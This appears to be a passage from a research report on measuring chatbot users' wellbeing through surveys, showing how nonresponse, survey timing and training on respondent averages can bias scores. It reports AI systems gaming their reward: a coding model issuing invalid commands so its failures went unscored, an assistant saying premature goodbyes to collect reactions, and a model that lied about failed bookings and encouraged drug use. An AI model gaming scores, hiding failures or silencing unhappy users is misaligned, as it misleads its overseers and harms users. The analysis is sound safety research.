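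Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction that separates whether users liked the reply from whether they were inclined to act on their opinion. This gives four groups, and the only users who copy the reply are those who liked it and were inclined to act.

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the reply | Copy | No copy |
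| Disliked the reply | No copy | No copy |

The method trains two models together. One estimates the chance a that a user likes a given reply, and the other the chance t that a user is inclined to act. If nobody copied the reply, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

a × (1 − t) / (1 − a × t)

Suppose users like 80% of both factual answers and casual replies, but t, the chance that they copy a reply they like, is 90% for factual answers and 10% for casual replies. There is then a 29% chance that the user liked an uncopied factual answer, and a 78% chance that they liked an uncopied casual reply. In training, the uncopied casual reply counts as 78% liked and 22% disliked instead of fully disliked. The two models then update their estimates, and the process repeats.

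Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with known labels, after hiding some of the labels to imitate missing signals. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explain.

| Dataset | Uncopied counts as disliked | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
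| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, and several earlier methods don't treat it that way either. The benefit was greatest when signals were scarce. On UltraFeedback, the new method led the naive one by about 0.65 when 10% of liked replies produced a signal and by 0.10 when 90% did.

The researchers also used the reward models to train small assistants to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, an AI judge rated 93% of one assistant's replies safe after training with the new method, compared with 84% after training with the naive method.

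These results provide little evidence of how well the method would work with real users. According to the paper, the simulation hid liked replies at random, so simulated users were no more likely to copy a good factual answer than a good joke. The correction was developed mainly to account for that difference in real users' copying. The method also assumes that people copy only replies they like, but someone may copy a terrible reply to complain about it.

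The proof that the method is unbiased applies only if its estimates of the four groups are correct, which cannot be established from copying data alone. If users copy 8% of casual replies, they may like 80% of the replies and copy a tenth of those, or like 10% and copy four fifths of those. To find out which, a company would have to ask a random sample of users whether they liked replies they had not copied.

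## Asking at a good moment, at random, or weeks later

A company that asks users how they are doing has to decide when to ask. It chooses which sessions (visits to the app) lead to a survey and at what point in the conversation the question appears, such as after the first reply or when the user says thanks. It can also ask about a conversation later, whether seconds or a month after it ends. These choices all affect who sees the question, and the same person may answer differently at different times.

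### The point within a conversation

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a worry. The chatbot settles it for 60 of them within five messages, and they leave with their wellbeing at 8 out of 10. The other 40 stay worried, with their wellbeing at 4, and send 20 messages each. Fifty people in the first group type "thanks", as do 5 in the second. Even if everyone who sees the survey question answers it, the average wellbeing score depends on when the question appears.

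| When the question appears | Settled users asked | Stuck users asked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of every conversation | 60 | 40 | 6.40 |
| After the tenth message | 0 | 40 | 4.00 |
| When the user types "thanks" | 50 | 5 | 7.64 |

Only the method in the first row gives the right average, and it is hard to carry out. A chatbot can't easily tell whether a user has finished or just stepped away, and many people close the window as soon as they've read the answer. Any rule based on what happens in the chat, such as how long it runs or whether the user says something polite, partly selects users by how well the chat went. OpenAI's break reminder follows such a rule, because only long sessions trigger it.

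### Heavy users get more prompts

Many products show a prompt in a random share of sessions. This sounds neutral, but it gives people who use the product more a greater chance of being asked. Suppose an assistant has 20 heavy users with 30 sessions a week each, who score 5, and 80 light users with 3 sessions a week each, who score 7. The heavy users account for 20 × 30 = 600 sessions and the light users for 80 × 3 = 240. If every session is equally likely to lead to a prompt and everyone answers, the expected average is

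(600 × 5 + 240 × 7) / 840 = 5.57

The average per person is (20 × 5 + 80 × 7) / 100 = 6.60. Heavy users are a fifth of the people but account for 71% of the sessions, so the session average understates how users are doing by more than a point. It does correctly measure how the person in a typical session is doing.

Limiting how often each user is prompted helps only partly. Suppose the company prompts in 10% of sessions but never asks anyone twice in a week. A heavy user still has a 96% chance of being prompted (1 − 0.9^30), compared with 27% for a light user (1 − 0.9^3). The company would expect about 19 answers from heavy users and 22 from light users, with an average of 6.06.

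The error goes the other way if heavy users are happier. With the two scores swapped, the session average would be 6.43 and the average per person 5.40. If the company knows how many sessions each person had, it can correct either error by giving less weight to answers from people it was more likely to ask.

That correction does not help when a person's mood differs between the days they use the app and the days they don't. Someone might rate their mood 7 on five days of the week and 4 on the other two, and open the chatbot only on the bad days. Every answer they give in the app would be a 4, although their average for the week is 6.1. Someone who uses it only on good days would give answers that are too high.

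People who no longer open the app never see a prompt in it, however the company picks sessions. If another 20 people in the example had left last month and now scored 4, the average over all 120 would be 6.17, but a random sample of current users would still give 6.60.

### Does low mood make people miss prompts?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades in experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment. Participants get several prompts a day on their phones and report how they feel at that moment. If they ignore prompts when they feel bad, the results will overstate how happy they are, even if the prompts arrive at random times.

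Some studies find that people answer fewer survey prompts when they are stressed. King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning*, cite a study of 261 people by Murray and colleagues, in which stress and negative feelings at one prompt made people less likely to answer the next. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* reports that stressful events and drinking alcohol particularly reduced answering. It also lists high distress among the factors that can affect who takes part at all, an effect that no analysis of missed prompts would detect.

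Other results conflict, even on whether good or bad feelings go with missing a prompt. *Uncovering the Missing Pieces* reviews earlier work and reports that enthusiasm was the only feeling that predicted answering among 450 students. Among more than 1,000 adults, those who had felt disturbed at the previous prompt or were away from home were more likely to miss the next one. But in a study of adolescents and smoking, a good mood and being away from home were linked to missing the next prompt.

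Several studies find no link between missed prompts and mood or symptoms. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, German psychotherapy outpatients answered 85% of prompts on average, and suicidal thoughts at one prompt did not predict a missed answer at the next (p = 0.86). *A pilot study on ecological momentary assessment in asylum-seeking children and adolescents* found no correlation between symptoms and the share of prompts answered, which was only 40.5%. But with about 40 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and it excluded anyone who answered fewer than three prompts.

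Like tests of whether baseline scores predict dropout, most of these studies can't detect a change that comes after the last answer. Someone may report feeling calm at noon, have a furious argument at two and ignore the prompt at three. The outpatient study's conclusion that its answers were probably missing at random therefore does not follow from its null result.

In *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) got around this by having 228 university students wear an audio recorder for a week while receiving up to four prompts a day. The researchers coded 46 variables from the audio around each prompt, whether or not the student answered it. Across 3,678 observations, they found very little evidence that missed prompts were related to the things such studies usually measure. This is probably the best evidence that missed prompts can be harmless. However, Sun and colleagues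 limit this conclusion to relatively healthy students, and a recorder can't detect misery that a student doesn't express audibly.

Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, used phone data to try to predict whether people would answer survey prompts. They sent 26,750 prompts to 592 people in Germany, who answered 78.2% of them, and tested 402 variables as predictors. Given one answered and one missed prompt, their best model identified the answered one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from how often and how quickly the person had answered before. Without those variables, the figure fell to 59%. People were somewhat more likely to answer at home and less likely to answer on a train, while variables describing their psychological situation added almost nothing to the predictions.

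Past answering strongly predicted whether people would answer again, which suggests that a company should worry more about people who never answer than about people who skip a prompt on a bad afternoon. A habit of not answering could be related to long-term wellbeing, but personality and demographic variables predicted answering poorly even after Reiter and Schoedel removed past answering from the model.

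These findings may not carry over to chatbot users, because the participants had agreed to take part and many were paid. Reiter and Schoedel put the usual share of missed prompts in such studies at 10% to 30%. When most users ignore a question, the same difference in mood between those who answer and those who don't would distort the average more.

### Prompts tied to events

Researchers sometimes send survey prompts after an event instead of at random times. For example, they might send a question about exercise when a phone's sensors detect walking, or about charging habits when someone plugs the phone in. This works well for studying the event but is riskier for measuring how people are doing in general, because their mood around the event may not be typical.

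A good response rate can't rule out bias from when people are prompted. In *Feasibility and acceptability of 7-day smartphone-based, activity-triggered Ecological Momentary Assessment*, older adults on low incomes missed prompts about equally often whatever the time of day, the day of the week or the number of steps they had just taken. That is reassuring about missed prompts, but it can't show whether participants felt the same when no prompt was triggered. Reiter and Schoedel's participants likewise received prompts only while actively using their phones, so the study has no answers from times when they weren't.

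There is a reasonable case for choosing when to ask, because random prompts interrupt people at work, in conversation or on the road. *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?* describes how demanding this is for participants. Someone who gets a question at a natural pause is less likely to be annoyed and more likely to answer with care. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, cited by King and colleagues, a system that learned when people were receptive got response rates more than 38% higher than those of a fixed schedule. Decency is another reason for a chatbot to choose the moment, since a user describing a crisis should get help rather than a pop-up survey.

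But people may also be happier at receptive moments. King and colleagues tested this on 45 healthy young adults in Belgium, who wore sensors for ten days and received ten prompts a day at random times. Thirteen questions about mood gave a score from 13 to 91, where higher meant worse. An algorithm then sorted the moments into two groups by the participants' physiology, mainly their heart signals.

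| Group of moments | Prompts answered | Average mood score (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| More receptive | 85% | 24.3 |
| Less receptive | 78% | 27.3 |

To compare random prompts with well-timed ones using these figures, suppose that half of all moments belong to each group and that mood does not affect answering within a group. The true average would then be 25.8. Random prompts would slightly underrepresent the less receptive moments and give a respondent average of 25.74, an error of 0.06 points. Prompts sent only at the more receptive moments would give an average of 24.3, an error of 1.5 points. The response rate would rise from about 82% to 85%, but the bias would be more than twenty times as large.

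King and colleagues' own estimate is bigger. They calculated that letting a model choose receptive moments would make average mood look more than 3 points better, or 0.29 standard deviations. They never ran such a system, but used a second model to predict mood at the moments the first would have chosen. The second model was typically off by about 7 points and tended to predict better moods than people reported. This could account for some of the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

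A company can keep part of the benefit by picking the session at random and then waiting for a pause before asking. Users who leave in frustration before any pause would still be missing, so the company would need to count them as selected users who did not answer.

### Asking only satisfied customers

Some businesses choose which customers to ask for public reviews in order to raise their ratings. In a practice known as review gating, a company first asks customers privately how things went, then invites the happy ones to post a public review and sends the others to a complaint form.

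Suppose 700 of a business's 1,000 customers would give it five stars and 300 would give it two, an average of 4.1. If the business asked everyone for a public review and a fifth of each group posted one, the public average would also be 4.1. If it asks only the 700 satisfied customers and a fifth of them post, it gets 140 five-star reviews. If 5% of the unhappy customers post without being asked, they add 15 two-star reviews. Without any fake reviews, the public average is then (140 × 5 + 15 × 2) / 155 = 4.7.

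App developers can get a milder version of the same effect by asking for a rating just after a user has won a game or finished a task. Apple's design guidance suggests moments like these, on the grounds that the person has by then used the app enough to judge it. Apple also limits its standard rating prompt to three appearances per app in 365 days. Google sets an unpublished quota for its own prompt and tells developers not to ask beforehand whether the user likes the app, which would allow gating. These limits spare users some annoyance, but they also give developers more reason to save their prompts for good moments.

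The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law in the United States, treats some of this as potentially illegal. Under its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, it may be unfair or deceptive for a seller to invite only customers with very positive feedback to post reviews elsewhere, if this makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise be.

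The FTC has also acted against companies that hide bad reviews they have received. In 2022 the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million over allegations that it had automatically published four- and five-star reviews on its website while holding back hundreds of thousands of lower ones. A rule that took effect in October 2024 forbids a business that has suppressed reviews for being negative from presenting those on its site as all or most of the reviews it received. The rule does not itself ban inviting only happy customers to leave reviews, so gating still falls under the older, more general law against unfair and deceptive practices.

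These rules protect people who read reviews, but they don't require companies to measure wellbeing fairly for their own use. A company that advertised an average collected only at happy moments could still plausibly face a claim of deception. When an inflated score is used internally, it mainly misleads the company itself, which may not have chosen the timing to inflate the score. A product team that waits until a task is completed to survey people, so as not to annoy them, gets much the same bias as a developer who does so to collect five-star ratings.

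### Ratings before and after people act on advice

A rating given straight after a reply records what the user thought of the advice before trying it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Claude might undermine users' own judgment. They looked for three risks:

- Reality distortion: Claude confirms a belief that is probably false, for example that the user is the target of a conspiracy.
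- Value judgment distortion: the user leaves moral verdicts to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, or sends messages that Claude has written word for word.

Another Claude model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Anthropic estimates that, in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe risk occurred in about 1 in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each.

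Sharma and colleagues examined what users thought of such conversations using a separate set of 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for each of the three kinds of distortion. The same pattern appeared within different topics, so it did not arise merely because people rate personal chats more kindly than failed attempts at coding.

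The ratings looked different where users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them.

| Type of distortion | Thumbs-up rate when there was a risk | Thumbs-up rate when it appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above 79.8% | Above 79.8% |
| Value judgment | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |
| Action | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |

The examples help explain the reversal. Users who asked for a ready-made message to a partner or relative often accepted it with a word like "perfect". Some came back after sending it and wrote that they had regretted it instantly, or that the message "wasn't me". A thumbs-up button shown with the draft would have collected their ratings when they were most satisfied. Claude has also been especially likely to flatter users who ask about relationships. In a later study, Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 25% of conversations seeking relationship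 guidance, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. It reports that training roughly halved the relationship figure between two versions of its Opus model.

The low and high ratings behind the reversal come from different conversations, because the researchers did not ask the same people twice. They also often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. Someone who sent Claude's message and was glad of it would be less likely to end up in that group. The analysis therefore shows that advice of a kind people like at first can lead to regret, but it does not show what share of users would change their minds.

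It also leaves out people who regretted the advice and never returned to the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs of harmful actions in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations and think this is probably an underestimate, partly for that reason.

The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while risky conversations became more common among those rated. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improved, fewer people may have had basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings. The approval rate could therefore have risen because people complained less about problems such as broken code, as well as because advice improved.

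### How long to wait

The right delay depends on the advice. A user can regret a text message within minutes, while the results of leaving a job may take a year to show. Waiting does not help when users never notice the mistake, as with reality distortion. Some users who adopted false beliefs ended relationships or lost money, yet most went on believing and rated the conversations well. If asked a month later whether Claude had helped, they would probably still say yes. Asking about their loneliness or finances might reveal the damage, because they could answer accurately without blaming the chatbot.

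A delay also gives people time to drop out. Suppose 1,000 users get help with a difficult message, and 85% are satisfied at the time. Four weeks later, 700 are still satisfied and 300 regret sending it. The company surveys everyone again. 30% of the satisfied users answer, but only 10% of those with regrets do, and many of that group have stopped using the assistant.

| | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Share satisfied |
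|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once (40% of both groups) | 340 | 60 | 85% |
| All users after four weeks | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Answers after four weeks | 210 | 30 | 87.5% |

Although the later survey asks a better question, its result is less accurate. Satisfaction fell from 85% to 70%, but the survey results suggest that it rose. In this example, the later survey is further from the truth than the immediate one whenever satisfied users are more than about 2.4 times as likely to answer as users with regrets.

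A longer delay also leaves more time for other changes to affect people's answers, such as the new school year that coincided with Anthropic's September survey. A company can shorten the delay so that fewer people drop out, but then it learns less about consequences. It can also email the later question, since a prompt inside the app would reach only people who still use it.

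## How an assistant trained on the score could change who answers

Once a company uses its average wellbeing score to improve its assistant, the assistant's behavior can affect who answers. An optimizer is any process that changes an assistant to raise a score. Reinforcement learning does this by making a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned high scores. A company can also test several versions on users and keep the one that scores best. Either process can raise the average by making people happier or by changing which people answer, and the company can't tell which happened from the average alone.

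### Two ways to raise the respondent mean

Write E[ ] for the average over all N users. The earlier formula for the respondent mean, M, is then

M = E[pY] / E[p]

Now change one user slightly, someone with score Yᵢ and response probability pᵢ. Calculus gives two rates:

change in M per extra point of wellbeing = pᵢ / (N × E[p])

change in M per unit increase in pᵢ = (Yᵢ − M) / (N × E[p])

The first is never negative, but it is small for people who rarely answer. The second is negative for anyone who scores below M, so M rises when such people answer less, even if nobody's wellbeing changes. If such a user stops answering completely, M rises by exactly as much as it would if their score rose to the average of everyone else's answers.

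In the earlier example of 1,000 users, M is 6.76 and the true mean is 6.20. The 200 deteriorating users score 3 and answer 10% of the time. The next two cases compare what a new version of the assistant might do.

- It helps 50 of the deteriorating users, who rise from 3 to 5. Only five of them answer, so the collected scores rise by 10 in total and M by 10/340 = 0.03. The true mean rises by 0.10.
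- It makes the deteriorating users less likely to answer, at 2% instead of 10%. Four of them answer instead of 20, so M becomes (320 × 7 + 4 × 3) / 324 = 6.95, a rise of 0.19. The true mean does not change.

An optimizer that uses only M would favor the second version by more than six to one. Even raising all 200 deteriorating users from 3 to 5 would add only 0.12 to M, though it would raise the true mean by 0.40.

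The score a user needs to raise the average also increases as the average, M, rises. A user at 6.9 raises the average when M is 6.76 but lowers it once M reaches 6.95. If the process continued, it would eventually favor answers from only the very happiest users.

### Skipping the conversations nobody scored

Reinforcement learning usually works on batches of conversations and subtracts a baseline, often the batch average, from each score. Training then makes replies from conversations that scored above the baseline more likely and replies from those below it less likely. The simplest way to handle a conversation without a score is to skip it.

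Let b be the baseline, and let E[ ] now average over conversations. Only answered conversations contribute, so the average update pushes the model toward a higher value of

E[p(Y − b)] = E[pY] − b × E[p]

where b stays fixed during the update. If b is the average of the answers, then b = M, and the effect of any small change in the model on this expression is E[p] times its effect on M. Training that skips unanswered conversations therefore climbs the respondent mean, with the same incentive to silence people who score below it.

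Skipping the survey has the same effect on training as giving the conversation an exactly average score. If an unhappy user answers with a 3, training makes the assistant's replies in that conversation less likely, but if the same user closes the survey, the likelihood of those replies doesn't change. Training therefore favors replies that discourage unhappy users from answering. Some training methods use a separate baseline for each user, predicted from what the company knows about them. The incentive is then to discourage answers from users whose scores would be lower than predicted.

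Something similar happened with Composer, a coding model that Cursor, a code editor company, trains on the reactions of real users. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, for instance to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

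Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not get a bad score for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Without that adjustment, the model would have made far fewer edits. In both cases, the model kept its own likely failures from being scored, although no user went silent. Silencing an unhappy user would raise the score for the same reason.

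### Giving silence a score

A company could count every silent user as zero. The average is then E[pY], which is 2.30 in the example, and silencing an unhappy user lowers it. But each additional answer adds its full score, so the quickest way to raise the average is to press contented users to answer. The table compares several rules, and its last three columns show how much each change would move the average.

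| Treatment of silent users | Starting average | 50 users rise from 3 to 5 | Deteriorating users answer 2%, not 10% | Stable users answer 50%, not 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6.76 | +0.03 | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| Count them as 0 | 2.30 | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.56 |
| Count them as 5 | 5.60 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Repeat their last answer | 6.92 | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0 |
| True mean | 6.20 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |

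The fourth row assumes that everyone answered 7 in an earlier survey, before 200 of them got worse. Reusing nonrespondents' old answers removes the assistant's reason to press stable users to respond, but it rewards the assistant when users who have since got worse don't respond.

If the company assigns silent users a score of c, the average is higher when users with true scores below c stay silent and those with true scores above c answer. An assistant trained on that average therefore has an incentive to influence who answers, unless c equals each user's own true score, which the company doesn't know.

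Penalizing missing answers has a similar drawback. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, point out that penalizing missing rewards can shift an evaluation away from the outcome it was supposed to measure. Their own method estimates a missing score from later data, such as a patient's subsequent lab results. It requires that the later data carry information about the missing score and that, given the patient's condition, treatment and true score, later events are unrelated to whether the score is missing. A chatbot company has no later data on users who have left.

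Computer scientists study a general version of this problem, in which a program's actions affect whether it observes its reward, but unobserved rewards still count. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example where observing the reward carries a penalty, so the best policy is to collect it unobserved. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the task stays the same if a human supervisor leaves, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. Its method assumes the worst about outcomes the program can never observe. For a wellbeing survey, this would mean giving users who don't respond the lowest possible score, which would bring back the incentive to press people for answers.

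Meta has trained a model on user feedback and counted missing responses as zero, though the feedback was reactions to messages, not wellbeing ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Meta's assistant to get heart reactions. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and the rest counted as zero. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, and one trained less strongly received 9.7% more.

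People often give a heart as they finish a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained hardest. In some conversations, the model repeatedly said goodbye to people who had not finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

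A user who sends a heart is responding and giving a rating in the same act, so the test can't show how much of the 28% came from users who liked the replies more and how much came from users who were equally pleased but were prompted to react more often. The increase in goodbyes suggests that prompting played some part.

### How replies could affect who answers

The end of a conversation is an obvious place for an assistant to influence who responds. Someone who has just received a warm farewell may be happy to answer a question, while someone whose problem the assistant has brushed aside may close the window. The effect can also reverse over time. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines farewells meant to stop people leaving, such as "I exist solely for you". The paper predicted that anger at such a message might keep a person typing, but only briefly.

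If the assistant responds to distress by changing the subject or offering quick reassurance, an unhappy user may also say less and leave before the survey appears. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues found a related effect in simulations of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI (*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, 2026). They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, then had the chatbot choose replies based on different combinations of those predictions.

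When the assistant chose replies only to make users agree with it, the predicted share of returning users rose by 1.5 percentage points. Signs of distress became 2.9 points less frequent, but users' messages also became 2.4 words shorter on average. The researchers concluded that the simulated users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. An analyst who judged wellbeing from the chat text would have been misled even though no survey answers were missing.

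An assistant's replies can also affect which users come back, and so who can answer the next survey. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, among people who had developed delusional beliefs, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, since people who were already attached may have both prompted such messages and stayed longer. Still, a company that surveys its remaining users would hear more from people drawn to this kind of chat and less from people it repels.

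Finally, a model may have some control over who sees the survey. If the survey appears when users say thanks, the model can affect who sees it by giving replies that elicit thanks. A company could also let the model decide when to show the survey. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's character chatbots, in which the model already decides when a picture would enliven a conversation. If the model also decided when to show a survey, and the company trained it on the answers, it could learn to show the survey only to users who seemed content.

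### Training on conversations and choosing between versions

Training on single conversations can only use effects that appear in those conversations' data. For example, it can pick up how a farewell affects who answers a survey at the end of a chat. But if a reply makes someone stop using the product and miss a survey the next month, that reply never gets a score.

Choosing between whole versions by their long-run average scores can select for both effects. Suppose a company tests ten versions that are equally good for users, but by accident the share of deteriorating users who answer ranges from 2% to 18%. The average scores will range from 6.95 down to 6.60, and the company will keep the highest-scoring version, which is the one whose deteriorating users answer least often. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no information about the survey. If the company builds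 its next ten versions from that one, the bias can grow, and statistical corrections developed for an earlier version may no longer be accurate.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated the difference with simple programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one test, programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered a program's reward by half a point on the current turn but raised it by a full point on the next. The researchers trained the programs to maximize only the current turn's reward, so they should always have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

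The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that cooperated scored well because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the process copied them. In large populations cooperation often became common, although the reward had not changed. A chatbot version that loses its unhappy users early in a test has the same advantage, because its later average scores come from the happier users who remain.

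The researchers also set Q-learning, a standard method, to count only the current reward. It still kept cooperating in three of five runs, even without selection between programs, because it attributed the benefit of its previous choice to its current one. Training on immediate rewards therefore does not guarantee that a model will ignore its long-run effects on users.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommended articles. Readers came back more often if the top article interested them and less often if it did not. Over 20 runs with 20 recommenders each, population-based training improved predictions of what readers would click but also made the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

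The researchers built readers' departure into the simulation, so the result shows that selection speeds up such a shift but doesn't show that real readers would leave. They also tried rotating the programs between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier effects. This remedy worked well in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

Companies now select chatbot versions in a similar way. Nie and colleagues report that Meta tested eight successive versions of its character chatbots on the public between 2024 and 2025, each for seven days, and that seven of the eight increased engagement. One of Meta's two measures, engagement depth, is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all during the test. Like the respondent mean, it leaves out people who stay away.

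In the earlier example, 20 heavy users have 30 sessions a week each and 80 light users have 3, for an average of 8.4. If half the light users left, the average would rise to 12, although total use would fall from 840 sessions to 720. Meta's other measure, engagement breadth, averages over everyone in the test group, so it would fall. In Meta's tests the two measures mostly rose together, so there is no sign that depth rose because people left.

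Training and version selection can also push in the same direction. This happened with the overly agreeable ChatGPT update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other safeguards. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because users in tests had rated it favorably.

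In addition to ratings, the company had come to treat the share of users returning each day and each week as a key measure of ChatGPT's success, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The New York Times. None of these accounts examines whether the update changed which users gave ratings.

### Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to have shown a language model learning to change who answers a survey, though several have shown models learning to exploit users' feedback in other ways.

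The best-known study is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and covered therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging violence and drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

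The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Keeping unhappy users from answering a survey would also mean treating a minority differently, and people often make their unhappiness obvious in what they write.

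When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. This comes close to avoiding a score, because a customer who gives up on a trip has no failed booking to complain about. But the researchers did not test whether training could change which users gave feedback.

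Two years later, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites the study as evidence that models trained on feedback target the most susceptible users. It also describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbot advisers had a hidden aim. People's odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

More recent work has included users who sometimes say nothing. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do simulated online shopping by day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one condition, a separate model judged each attempt from the user's reaction, and training left out attempts that met with silence or an unclear reply. An early version of this judge mistook polite thanks after failed attempts for approval. Three of the five models trained with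 it collapsed after learning from those failures on the first night.

Kongsilp also tested customer service conversations in which customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. Here the judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it approved, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it. Nightly training on a biased selection of feedback can therefore ruin a model, even if most users are polite and honest. But the study did not test whether a model could learn to make dissatisfied users go silent.

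### Reasons for doubt

Training will probably rarely teach a model to suppress survey answers, partly because the signal is sparse. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to model than immediate reactions. Zhu and colleagues found that predictions of whether a user would return barely differed between candidate replies. Choosing replies on those predictions alone raised predicted retention only half as much as using a mixture of 26 signals. A monthly wellbeing survey that most people ignore would give a model even less to learn from.

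Few companies seem to train on such surveys. Zhu and colleagues say that depression questionnaires are impractical at their scale because they burden users and because dropout biases the results. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators' judgments for its character chatbots. Nie and colleagues describe using users' own signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question. They trained the model on one reply at a time.

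Ordinary software outside the model usually decides whom to ask. The model probably also has little influence over whether people answer. In Reiter and Schoedel's study of phone surveys, a person's past habit of answering predicted response much better than their situation at the time did. If that is also true of chatbot users, one conversation will not have much effect on whether they answer.

The live test of Ash gives some idea of how large the effects could be. Over three weeks, with about 6,700 users per version, the optimized chatbot increased the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points. In the example of 1,000 users, half the deteriorating group stayed. If a new version lowered that share by the same amount, from 50% to 47.4%, the respondent mean would rise by only 0.01.

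With 100,000 users per version, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.007, so a gain of 0.01 would be hard to detect. With a million users per version, it would be easy to detect. But a version that lifted 20 of every 1,000 users from 3 to 5 would raise the respondent mean by the same 0.01 as one that only drove a few unhappy people away, so a company that selects on this score would have no reason to prefer the first.

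The Ash result also suggests the opposite effect, because that chatbot became better at keeping users. A company that rewards retention as well as wellbeing scores has a reason to keep unhappy users, so more of them would remain to answer. For most commercial products, this pressure is probably stronger than any pressure to lose unhappy users. It is weaker where a company judges retention only by total numbers, since new or happier users can replace those who leave.

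These points make it unlikely that a model trained with current methods would suppress survey responses in a way that looks deliberate. They are weaker arguments against the risk from version selection, which requires only a large number of users and an average that excludes people who don't respond.

Jackson and colleagues also argue, as a reason for optimism, that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when a model fails them and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. Cursor had a good chance of finding out about broken commands because they interrupt people's work, but someone who stops answering a wellbeing survey is unlikely to report it as a fault.

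## Weighting, selection models and bounds: what can be corrected afterwards

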